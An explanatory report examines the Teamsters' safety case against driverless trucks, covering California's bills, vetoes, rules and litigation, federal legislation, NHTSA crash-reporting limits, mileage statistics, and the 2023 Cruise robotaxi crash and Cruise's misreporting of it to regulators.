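# The Teamsters' safety arguments against driverless trucks and the evidence behind them

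## What do the Teamsters say is unsafe about driverless trucks, and what do they want done?

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is a labor union with about 1.3 million members in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. Hundreds of thousands of them drive for a living, many for the parcel company UPS. Since 2017 the union's officers have told lawmakers that self-driving trucks could endanger the public, and since at least 2022 they have argued that a commercial truck should have a trained person in the cab however good its software is.

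A heavy truck here means one over 10,000 pounds, the threshold in California's rules and bills. That includes many delivery trucks, and a fully loaded tractor-trailer may weigh 80,000 pounds. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, such as on certain highways in fair weather. Nobody needs to watch the road while it is driving. The industry's scale of automation runs from 0 to 5, and levels 3 to 5 count as ADS. A level 3 system may still need a person to take over when it requests it. A level 4 system must work without human help within its set conditions, and a level 5 system would have no such limits.

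A supervised truck has an automated driving system (ADS) and a trained person in the cab who can take over, while a driverless truck has nobody in the cab who is expected to take over. The union's bills would leave supervised trucks legal, so the dispute is about removing that person. The dispute is no longer hypothetical, because Aurora, a leading developer, planned to have more than 200 self-driving trucks by the end of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*.

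### The safety argument, step by step

The union has never set out its safety case in one place. The pieces lie in testimony to Congress by Ken Hall (2017), in *Testimony of Ken Hall*, by Doug Bloch (2022), in *Testimony of Doug Bloch*, and by Cole Scandaglia (2026), in *Testimony of Cole Scandaglia*; in the federal policy principles that the Teamsters published in 2023; and in the August 2026 press release in which the Teamsters announced a lawsuit against California. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

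1. Robotaxis, the passenger cars that an ADS drives for hire, already fail on public streets. Peter Finn, co-chair of Teamsters California, said in August 2026 that new evidence of danger from Waymo's robotaxis arrives every day.
2. Trucks are heavier and faster, so the same failures would do more harm. Finn spoke of trucks up to 16 times heavier, at highway speed. Bloch had told a House subcommittee in February 2022 that automation does nothing to shorten a heavy truck's stopping distance or soften its impact on a smaller vehicle.
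3. Companies disclose too little and vouch for their own safety. Scandaglia told a Senate subcommittee in June 2026 that federal law places only one special duty on automated vehicles: companies must report significant crashes under the Standing General Order, a 2021 order of the road safety agency NHTSA. He dismissed full self-certification as a box-checking exercise.
4. Technology fails, so a person must be aboard to take over. Bloch made this claim in 2022, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and union members' trouble with automatic emergency brakes in snow. The 2023 principles turned it into a demand for a human operator in every automated vehicle.

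Robotaxi failures, the weight of trucks and limited disclosure are all reasons for tighter regulation, but they do not by themselves justify requiring a person in the cab. A regulator could respond with independent testing, public crash data or limits on where the trucks may go. The demand for an operator rests on the claim that someone who has not been driving can notice the machine's failure and act in time. Bloch acknowledged this difficulty when he told the subcommittee that a disengaged driver differs in alertness and reaction time from one who is actively driving. He asked for alerts that would give the driver time to recover control.

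The union's use of robotaxis as evidence also conflicts somewhat with its earlier statements. Hall told senators in 2017 that the issues with automated trucks were "fundamentally different" from those with passenger cars, and Bloch repeated the phrase five years later. Finn now uses robotaxis to draw conclusions about trucks. Both positions can be right if automated cars and trucks make similar errors and differ only in the damage they cause, but then the union needs to give some reason to think that software that blocks a San Francisco intersection resembles software that drives a tractor-trailer down an interstate.

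### From keeping trucks out of the law to asking for one

Hall, then the union's general secretary-treasurer, testified in September 2017, while Congress was writing a bill on self-driving vehicles. He wanted trucks left out of the bill but did not ask for a person in the cab. *Teamsters boss files objections to driverless trucks* (Robotics & Automation News, 2017) reports that the House, with the union's support, had already exempted commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its version. Hall's concerns were fairly general. He asked how an 80,000-pound automated truck would move around a warehouse yard without injuring workers, and he raised the possibility of terrorists hacking a truck. He cited Volkswagen's emissions cheating and Takata's defective airbags as proof that market forces do not keep manufacturers honest.

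By 2022 the requests were much more specific. Bloch, the political director of the union's Northern California council, wanted a human operator in automated commercial vehicles "regardless of the level of automation", with special training and the same limits on working hours as other truck drivers. He wanted companies to report malfunctions and disengagements (moments when the automated mode shuts off or a person takes over) as well as crashes. He also wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. If companies did monitor trucks remotely instead, he said, each large truck should have its own monitor.

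The 2023 principles are the fullest list of demands the union has issued. They include:

- federal safety standards written for automated vehicles, covering how a vehicle detects objects and what it does when its technology fails, with no sales until a vehicle meets them;
- government approval of the conditions in which each system may drive;
- data recorders on every automated vehicle, and public reports of incidents, including those in which the human operator had to re-engage;
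- a licensed human operator in every automated vehicle, at every level of automation;
- wage replacement and retraining for workers who lose their jobs.

The list also includes a ban on carrying hazardous materials with no driver aboard. That ban would be redundant if every vehicle had an operator, so it seems to be a fallback.

In June 2026 Scandaglia, a deputy director in the union's political department, asked for a binding federal framework that goes beyond self-certification. He also wanted to bar people outside the United States from guiding vehicles on American roads, after Waymo disclosed that it used staff in the Philippines. He did not ask for a person in the cab in his written testimony. According to the Miami Herald, Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee would write the Senate's provisions, said at the hearing that he had heard the Teamsters wanted trucks included in federal legislation,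 and Scandaglia agreed. Hall had previously asked the same committee to leave trucks out.

The Teamsters most likely changed their position because driverless trucks were already being deployed. In 2017, leaving trucks out of a permissive bill denied them federal help. By 2026, as Scandaglia complained, commercial deployments were growing by the day with no federal framework. The lack of federal rules now favored the developers. Scandaglia's decision not to ask for a human operator was probably tactical too, since the union's California branch was still campaigning for one that summer and he told senators that AI in transportation should supplement workers, not replace them.

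### Two vetoes in California

The Teamsters pressed for a human operator in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had never allowed automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds. In January 2023 the DMV held a workshop on lifting that ban. The union responded by sponsoring Assembly Bill 316, which would have required human safety drivers in heavy trucks for at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023. He argued that the DMV already had the authority to regulate driverless trucks, worked with the highway patrol and NHTSA, and could suspend permits, but he did not argue that the trucks were safe. He also told the state's labor agency to study the effect on jobs.

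A nearly identical bill, AB 2286, followed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's staff analysis, *AB 2286* (2024), defines the "human safety operator" at the center of the union's campaign as a person trained to operate and shut off the vehicle who also meets every federal and state qualification for driving that type of vehicle. The bill would have required the operator to be physically present, but it allowed for the requirement to be lifted eventually. By 2030, or five years after testing began, the DMV would have reported to the legislature on safety and employment and recommended whether to keep the requirement. The department could then have issued a driverless deployment permit, but only with the express consent of the legislature and the governor, and no sooner than a year after an oversight hearing.

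Committee staff thought the main issue was whether legislators should trust the DMV to decide when a heavy truck no longer needs a person. They listed robotaxi incidents, including the 2023 Cruise crash, that happened after companies had certified that their cars could obey the rules of the road. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and the state Chamber of Commerce replied that the DMV and the highway patrol were experienced safety regulators, and that the bill would disrupt a rulemaking that had just begun.

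Newsom vetoed AB 2286 too. In the California Governor's Office's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), he pointed out that 35 jurisdictions had taken a different course. Trucking Dive reported that he also called the bill's timeline unrealistic. By then the DMV had published draft rules for heavy trucks and was taking comments on them. Overdrive's *California governor again spikes driverless truck ban* quoted Newsom as calling the choice between the state's workers and its technology companies a "false binary". In 2025 the union backed a human-operator bill in Texas, but it did not become law.

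### The 2026 rules and the lawsuit

The California DMV adopted its final rules on April 28, 2026. They allow companies to test and deploy heavy automated vehicles in the state (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California DMV, 2026), but companies must log test miles before they may run the vehicles without a driver. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora and another developer, Kodiak, had approval to test by mid-August.

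Teamsters California sued on August 5 in Alameda County Superior Court, mainly on procedural grounds. A California agency that adopts a "major" regulation, one with costs or benefits of $50 million or more in its first year, must prepare a public economic study called a standardized regulatory impact assessment. The DMV put the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and skipped the study. The union says the true figure is almost $288 million in direct costs, or almost $576 million with indirect ones, according to Riquelmy's Courthouse News article *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, which quotes the petition at length. Most of the difference seems to be what trucking developers would spend on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians to enter the state.

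The union's direct estimate could be five times too high and the rules would still cross the $50 million threshold, while the DMV's estimate would have to be more than eight times too low for them to cross it. The main question is probably whether investment that companies choose to make counts as an economic impact of the rule that permits it.

The union also says that the DMV failed to consider the risk to motorists who share the road with trucks still under test. The court may never need to rule on that claim, because a judge could find that the department owed the public an economic study and set the rules aside on that ground alone. The judge could do so without hearing any evidence about how driverless trucks behave, so a win for the union on that ground would not show whether the trucks are dangerous.

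The DMV and the state's finance department, both defendants, declined to comment to Courthouse News. The suit still appears to be pending, with no ruling reported by early December 2026. The union also has a political route, because Xavier Becerra, a candidate in the 2026 race for governor, promised to reverse the rules if elected.

### The federal bill

In 2026, Congress came closer than before to passing a federal law on automated trucks. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transportation bill, passed the House transportation committee on May 22 by 62 votes to 2 (Holland & Knight, 2026). Manufacturers would certify their own trucks using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill would require a person aboard only in vehicles that mainly carry minors or that carry hazardous materials, according to the law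 firm Sidley's summary, *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026).

That is well short of the 2023 principles, yet the union's general president, Sean O'Brien, praised the bill before the committee's vote as a framework "for state and local governments to build upon" (Teamsters, 2026). The Office of Rep. Fong, the congressman behind the trucking provisions, described them as a federal framework *over* state laws that require human drivers. Sidley's reading is closer to O'Brien's. Federal regulators can already set aside a state truck rule that is stricter than the federal one if it has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens commerce, but they have seldom done so. The bill would extend that power. A state could probably still require an operator, but it might one day have to show that the operator makes trucks safer.

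None of this is law. Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never voted on the bill and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January 2027. But Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chairman, wants to start from the bill's text.

### Is it really about jobs?

Critics say the safety argument is a cover. In *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the talk of 80,000-pound driverless vehicles serves "to conceal a labor protection argument". He granted that the union's procedural complaint against the DMV may have merit, but noted that the union asked for a full return to the old ban when it could have asked for the missing study.

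Dalton is at least partly wrong. According to Riquelmy, the union wants the judge to declare the rules a major regulation, which would require the state to complete an impact assessment. The union does also want the rules set aside in the meantime.

The Teamsters have repeatedly said they are worried about jobs, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding that concern behind safety arguments. Hall told the Senate in 2017 that the effect on livelihoods and wages was "the largest issue of them all". In its 2023 principles, the union rejected any federal legislation that ignores the workforce. When California approved its rules, the union promised a fight for "good jobs and safety on our roads", according to ABC7 News' *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*. The press release on the lawsuit calls self-driving trucks an existential threat to members' livelihoods.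 It is more plausible that the union leads with safety because safety persuades people who do not drive trucks.

Even if that is so, it does not show whether driverless trucks are dangerous. The developers who say their trucks are safe also have a financial interest. An interested party has reason to pick the evidence that suits it, so its figures need checking for what they leave out. Motive matters more where a claim rests on the union's word alone, as with Bloch's report of brake problems in snow.

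The union's motive also helps predict what would satisfy it. AB 2286 included a date for reviewing the evidence and a slow process for dropping the operator. The 2023 principles call for a person in the vehicle at every level of automation, with no review date, no process for dropping that requirement, and no safety record that would make the person unnecessary. This is easier to explain as a wish to keep drivers employed than as a judgment about risk.

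## What do federal crash reports show about automated trucks?

The reports companies file under the Standing General Order are the main federal record of automated vehicle crashes. They can reveal a dangerous defect, but they can't show whether driverless trucks crash more or less often than trucks with human drivers, because companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Driverless trucks have also driven too few miles for even a perfect record to prove much.

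### Which crashes companies must report

The order applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, which numbered 106 as of May 2026. The list attached to the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes the truck developers Aurora, Kodiak, Plus and Bot Auto, and the truck makers Daimler, Paccar and International. The order also covers cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person watches the road, but NHTSA publishes crash reports for those cars separately.

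For a vehicle with an ADS, the rules work like this:

1. There must be a crash on a public road, meaning a physical impact that causes damage, injury or death, or allegedly does. A truck that contributes to someone else's collision counts even if nothing touches it.
2. The ADS must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A failed attempt to switch it on also counts.
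3. If anyone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, the company has five calendar days to report after learning of the crash.
4. Other crashes are due by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Cheaper ones count only if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

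A news story or a lawsuit about a crash is enough to trigger the reporting deadline, so a company cannot wait until it has verified the facts. Fines for late or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

Under the 30-second rule, a company cannot leave out a crash just because its software handed over control right before impact. The reports therefore also include some crashes in which a person was driving at impact.

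NHTSA originally gave companies one day to report the more serious crashes and ten days to update the report. The amendment of April 2025, in force since that June, replaced this with the five-day deadline. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the old rule made companies keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also dropped most duplicate reports and added the $1,000 threshold. The crashes that now go unreported are mainly minor collisions in which someone else hits the automated vehicle. A truck that stopped in a highway lane and was struck at speed would almost certainly still be reported, so the amendment probably removes little information about serious truck crashes. However, it makes totals from before and after June 2025 hard to compare.

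In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the crash reporting for another three years. In its notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA left the order unchanged and said it planned to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### What the reports leave out

The biggest omission from the crash data is the number of miles driven. NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the data, that companies need not report their mileage or the size of their fleets. A company could therefore report more crashes than a rival simply because its vehicles drive more.

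NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) listed 130 ADS crashes in the order's first ten months. The agency now expects about 5,425 a year. The number of robotaxis on the road has grown enormously since that report, so the increase is almost no help in judging whether each mile has become more dangerous.

The federal crash report form has no field for who was at fault. In the 2022 summary, automated vehicles were most often damaged at the rear, which suggests that other drivers often ran into them, though this can also happen when an automated vehicle brakes for no reason. The company's written account of a crash might show who was at fault, but the company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of that account confidential, as well as whether the vehicle was operating within its approved conditions.

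Finally, the federal crash reports omit failures that end without an impact. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 316* (2023), the staff analysis of the union's first human-operator bill, describes robotaxis that blocked San Francisco traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. The city knew about them because people called 911. If a driverless truck stopped across a highway lane and everyone steered around it, the federal data would not include that failure either.

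NHTSA staff members Espeland (2026) and Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, both presented an analysis of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Espeland's slides state that "no safety claims are being made". However, Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, told senators on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association that data from NHTSA's crash-reporting order support the vehicles' "compelling safety record". Farrah also supplied the mileage missing from the crash data, 145 million miles by May 2025, but that figure comes from the association and combines cars and trucks.

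### The unions' request for more

The Teamsters have mostly cited the order as evidence of how little companies must disclose, as Scandaglia did in the Senate. When California adopted its truck rules, the union's leaders there said companies "still won't fully disclose safety data", according to Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026).

The most detailed request came in November 2023, a month after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The Teamsters signed a letter to the Department of Transportation and NHTSA, TTD's *27 Transportation Labor Groups Urge DOT & NHTSA to Launch Industry-Wide Investigation* (2023). TTD is the transportation department of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions. The groups wanted companies to report any significant departure from expected performance, including:

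- near collisions and malfunctions;
- interventions by remote staff;
- lost connections, and vehicles bunching together and blocking a street;
- driving into work sites or through police and fire cordons.

They also wanted each crash report to have fewer redactions and to come with police reports and visual evidence. The letter's list of incidents came from news reports, which lends some support to its complaint that social media had more information about these vehicles than the government did.

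NHTSA moved in the opposite direction with its 2025 amendment, and in 2026 it rejected similar proposals from other commenters. It said that near-miss reports would add to companies' work, that independent verification would delay reports, and that requiring mileage data would change the program's purpose. The agency considers the order an early-warning system for defects and says investigators can ask for mileage when they need it.

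The argument against collecting near-miss reports is fairly strong. Developers would have to agree on what a near miss is, and a company that logged its mistakes diligently would look worse than one that did not. Mileage would be easier to report because developers already record it, advertise it when it is flattering, and have to log it during testing in California. With monthly mileage from each company, split by vehicle type and by whether a person was aboard, crash counts could be converted into rates. NHTSA's refusal to collect mileage is hard to justify on grounds of burden.

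The agency may still find another way to deal with failures that do not cause crashes. The administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### The trucks' record so far

*The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher*, a December 2025 opinion article in Reason, counted 20 automated driving system (ADS) collisions that Aurora had reported since 2021. None injured a person, and the article describes a collision with a deer as the worst. It presents this record as evidence against the union's demand for human operators.

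Even if the count is exactly right, it is weak evidence. Aurora's trucks had driven about three million supervised miles when the company launched its driverless service in spring 2025. Human-driven trucks average about one injury crash over that distance, as worked out below, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have none about a third of the time. Aurora also tested passenger cars in the early years of the order, so some of the 20 collisions may not involve trucks.

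The larger problem is that most of those miles had a trained person in the cab. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a vehicle that veered into one of the company's trailers at more than 65 miles per hour. The software detected the vehicle and planned to move onto the shoulder. After the impact, the person aboard took control, slowed the truck and pulled over. Aurora says a driverless truck would do this by itself. That may well be true, but this crash did not test it. When a person takes over early enough to prevent a collision, there is no crash report. A supervised fleet's record reflects the software and the person together, so the union's opponents cannot use it to show that the person is unnecessary.

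People in the cab can also introduce errors. In April 2022 a truck run by the developer TuSimple suddenly turned left on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt, and TuSimple blamed human error. According to an internal report that the Wall Street Journal obtained, the people aboard had not properly restarted the driving system before engaging it, and it carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old.

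Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disputed that explanation in the same newspaper. They pointed out that the software had turned the wheel and that ordinary safeguards would have stopped it from obeying an old command or engaging when it was not ready. Their account is more convincing, because a safe design should expect the human mistake that started the sequence. The crash gives the union an example of truck software failing dangerously at highway speed. It does less to support the case for a human operator, since the truck already had one and still hit the barrier.

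Automated trucks have driven far fewer miles without supervision. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora had driven 440,000 "autonomous" miles as of June 2026. These are almost certainly driverless miles, since the supervised total was already several times higher. On many of these trips, an observer sat in the cab at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks, but Aurora did not expect the observer to drive.

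### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a truck drives *n* miles without a particular kind of event, such as an injury crash. If these events happen independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*.

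The Overdrive article reports that California requires heavy vehicles to complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one. A developer that completed either phase with no injury crashes would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 600 injury crashes per 100 million miles (3 ÷ 500,000).

Human drivers do far better than 600. Farrah cites 114,552 large trucks in injury crashes in 2023 and 5,969 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2022. Deaths fell to about 5,500 in 2023. Large trucks cover roughly 330 billion miles a year in the United States, so for every 100 million truck miles, about 35 trucks are in injury crashes and 1.7 or 1.8 people die, depending on the year.

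| Miles with no such event | Upper limit per 100 million miles | What the distance represents |
|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | about 680 | Aurora's total in June 2026 |
| 500,000 | 600 | One phase of testing in California |
| 8.6 million | 35 | Enough to match human-driven trucks on injury crashes |
| About 170 million | 1.8 | Enough to match human-driven trucks on deaths |
| 275 million | 1.09 | RAND's figure for deaths in all traffic |

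The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They applied the same formula to the 2013 death rate for all American traffic, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Trucks need fewer miles because the human record they have to match is worse.

These are minimum distances because they assume no events. One event raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and even a flawless truck will sometimes be hit by another driver. The calculation also assumes that future miles will resemble the test miles. A clean record on dry Texas interstates in daylight would not show how the trucks perform in snow in the Sierra Nevada, and a major software update could change the rate. The comparison somewhat favors the trucks, because the human figures include driving on city streets and in bad weather, which developers can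 avoid.

Driverless trucks could, however, build a meaningful injury record within a year or two of large-scale service, if someone published their mileage. If Aurora's planned fleet of 200 trucks averaged 150,000 miles a year each, it would cover the 8.6 million miles needed for injury data in under four months. Covering enough miles for data on deaths would take nearly six years.

California's requirement of half a million test miles is still a good way to find common faults, and a truck that cannot complete them cleanly should not go further. But completing them cannot show that a truck is as safe as a human driver.

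The union's side has also made a mistake with rates. The Committee on Transportation analysis says that the 2020 death rate in crashes involving a truck or bus, 0.177 per 100 million miles, was "higher than" the total rate of 1.34. It was lower, and it could never be higher, because both rates use the miles driven by all traffic, cars included, and the total already counts truck and bus crashes. Those crashes accounted for about 13% of all deaths.

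To measure the danger per mile of trucks and buses, the analysis should have divided by their own miles, about 11% of the total, which gives a rate of around 1.6. The staff were right that the rate is above average, though only modestly and not for the reason they gave. Even 1.6 overstates the gap somewhat, because it counts every death in a collision between a truck and a car against the truck's miles alone.

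### Can a safety case fill the gap?

Developers reply that test driving alone could never settle the question, and Kalra and Paddock agreed. A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence. Simulation can put the software through the same rare emergency thousands of times with small variations. Near misses are far more common than injuries, so developers can use them to find problems sooner. If trucks had 100 near misses for every injury crash, for example, a developer could learn as much about near misses in 86,000 miles as about injuries in 8.6 million.

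That reasoning is sound within limits, but it depends on assumptions that can be checked only against actual crashes. Software may not have the same ratio of near misses to injuries as human drivers. It could brake smoothly in nearly every emergency but fail to recognize an overturned trailer. Simulation is also limited, because engineers cannot simulate situations they have not thought of. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who led the writing of a safety standard for automated vehicles, has long argued that the danger lies in the large number of rare situations that designers did not foresee.

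Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that Kodiak considered its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks 93% complete in September, with a launch due by the end of the year. Outsiders can learn little from that figure because, unless someone else checks, the company chooses the claims it has to prove and decides when it has proved them. The remaining 7% could also include the hardest problems.

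The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which speaks for truckers who own their rigs, objects mainly to relying on companies' unverified safety claims. In March 2026 it opposed the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill on automated vehicles that is separate from the BUILD America 250 Act. The bill would require developers to write a safety case, but the government would not have to verify it and might never see it. Land Line's *Don’t take the driverless trucking company’s word for it, OOIDA says* (2026) quotes OOIDA's president, Todd Spencer, as saying that the bill relied on "unverified assertions of companies with a vested financial interest".

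The BUILD Act has drawn the same complaint. According to Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026), it requires a manufacturer to update the safety case before any significant change to the system. That at least addresses new software, but Jonathan Wood, a truck driver who spent 21 years in aircraft maintenance, told the magazine that this was still self-certification and compared it to Boeing's role in approving the 737 MAX. He wants independent tests, and public reports of disengagements and remote interventions as well as crashes.

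OOIDA and Wood are right about verification, because the weakest points of a safety case are likely to be ones its author missed. Koopman has also pressed for independent assessment. An outside reviewer with access to the test data could ask which hazards the company left out, how it validated its simulator, and what crash record would prove the case wrong. The reviewer could not supply the miles the trucks have yet to drive, but could require the company to publish them as they accumulate and to stop running the trucks if their injury rate rises above that of human drivers.

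## What do the Cruise crash and other robotaxi failures show about trucks?

The Cruise crash, the worst robotaxi failure the Teamsters cite, did happen, and Cruise gave the federal government a false record of it. The crash shows that driverless software can misread a collision in a way that injures someone, and that regulators may not hear about it from the company. It can't show how often a driverless truck would make the same mistake. The good safety record of Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, can't show that either, because it comes from cars on city streets.

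### The crash of October 2, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. The fullest account of the crash is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission along with an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise hired both firms, though many of their findings are unflattering to it.

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against the signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking. The Nissan's driver fled. The rest took less than 12 seconds:

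1. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed about 0.8 seconds before the Cruise car reached her.
2. The Cruise software began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, which cut the car's speed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. The left front wheel ran over her.
3. The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting her, for less than a tenth of a second.
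4. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.
5. It stopped for good 8.8 seconds after the impact. The software had not detected a person under the car. One wheel was turning out of step with the others, and the system treated this as a malfunction.

The fault lay in how the software chose what to do after a collision. It could stop at once or pull over out of traffic, depending partly on where the car had been hit. To locate the impact, it used tracking data from the moment before, when the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabeled that lane's edge. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

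### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video without commentary. At the meeting with NHTSA the connection was poor, and the employee showing the video paused it at the impact and never resumed. The DMV's officials said the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably tried to show the DMV the whole video, but a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive. Nobody from Cruise told either agency about the dragging. That afternoon San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the full video without interruption and immediately noticed that the car had moved again.

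NHTSA received the full video within hours. But Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports, filed one day and about a week after the crash, even though the form is supposed to include "post-crash details". A paralegal drafted both reports. Cruise added the dragging in a third report in November, after GM urged it to.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the car's behavior and the company's omission. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The firm had interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, also noted that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise, and that the report does not describe GM's internal discussions (Smith 2024, *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*).

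Cruise's later admission carries more weight than the law firm's finding. In November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years on conditions that included a $500,000 fine.

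### The recall and the end of Cruise

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that with the update, the car in the crash would have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Krisher, 2023, *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*).

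If that estimate is roughly right, road testing would probably have missed the fault. A fault that appears once in 10 million miles has about a 10% chance of showing up in the million test miles California requires of heavy trucks. For a fault that appears once in 100 million miles, the chance is about 1%.

Cruise also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*), and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). The magazine of ATU, a transit workers' union, put the settlement with the injured woman at about $10 million. In August 2024 Cruise recalled its fleet again, this time for unexpected braking (Urgent Communications, *Entire Cruise robotaxi fleet recalled for unexpected braking*).

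GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and a more competitive market, according to Krisher (2024), in *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Finn, of Teamsters California, said GM was "finally acknowledging" that robotaxis are not safe, in a statement carried by The Auto Channel's *Teamsters Speak Up About Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Development*, but GM did not acknowledge that. Still, Cruise had lost its permits, most of its leadership and about a quarter of its staff because of the crash, so safety was probably part of why the business failed.

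### Would a person in the car have helped?

In the union's first statement on the crash, when little was known, Finn said that a human operator "certainly could have avoided running the victim over" after the Nissan hit her (Teamsters). That is probably wrong about the impact, since Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking, so a human probably could have avoided dragging her.

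However, the operator in the union's bills would be supervising rather than driving. In this crash, that person would have had about 1.8 seconds between the impact and the car moving off, then another seven before it finally stopped. According to research cited by Exponent, drivers take about 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard and two to three to respond to an unexpected one at night. A supervisor with a foot near the brake might have prevented the dragging and would very likely have cut it short. This is the best support the crash gives the union's demand, although a human driver caused the crash and left the scene.

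The union has also overstated the harm the crash caused. A June press release by the Teamsters (2024) called it "a deadly pedestrian crash", but the woman survived. Fortune (2024) had described the crash as "not fatal" a month earlier, and the union itself had written in December 2023 that she was hospitalized (Teamsters (2023)). When NHTSA closed its investigation, it counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three with injuries and none with deaths (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025)).

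### The disputed ambulance delay

The union has blamed Cruise for one death, that of a man hit in San Francisco on August 14, 2023. A fire department report from the scene said that Cruise cars had kept the ambulance from leaving, and that the delay, "no matter how minimal, contributed to a poor patient outcome". Cruise replied that one of its cars had driven off promptly and the other had stopped to yield, leaving a clear lane that another ambulance used (KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*). Cruise also said the ambulance left about 90 seconds after paramedics put the man on a stretcher.

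In September it emerged that a city bus had struck the man. The fire chief and the city's transport agency said in a joint statement that the chief had "not attributed this pedestrian death" to Cruise, according to Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death* (2023). The quoted statement leaves open whether the cars delayed the ambulance, but it withdraws the city's apparent support for the claim that they contributed to his death.

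About a month later, the Teamsters wrote that Cruise cars "were implicated in the death of a pedestrian after blocking an ambulance". The union repeated this at a rally on October 24 (Teamsters Local 665, *Teamsters Stand Up for Safety*, 2023). The word "implicated" is defensible because firefighters at the scene had blamed the cars, but the union left out the bus and the city's correction both times.

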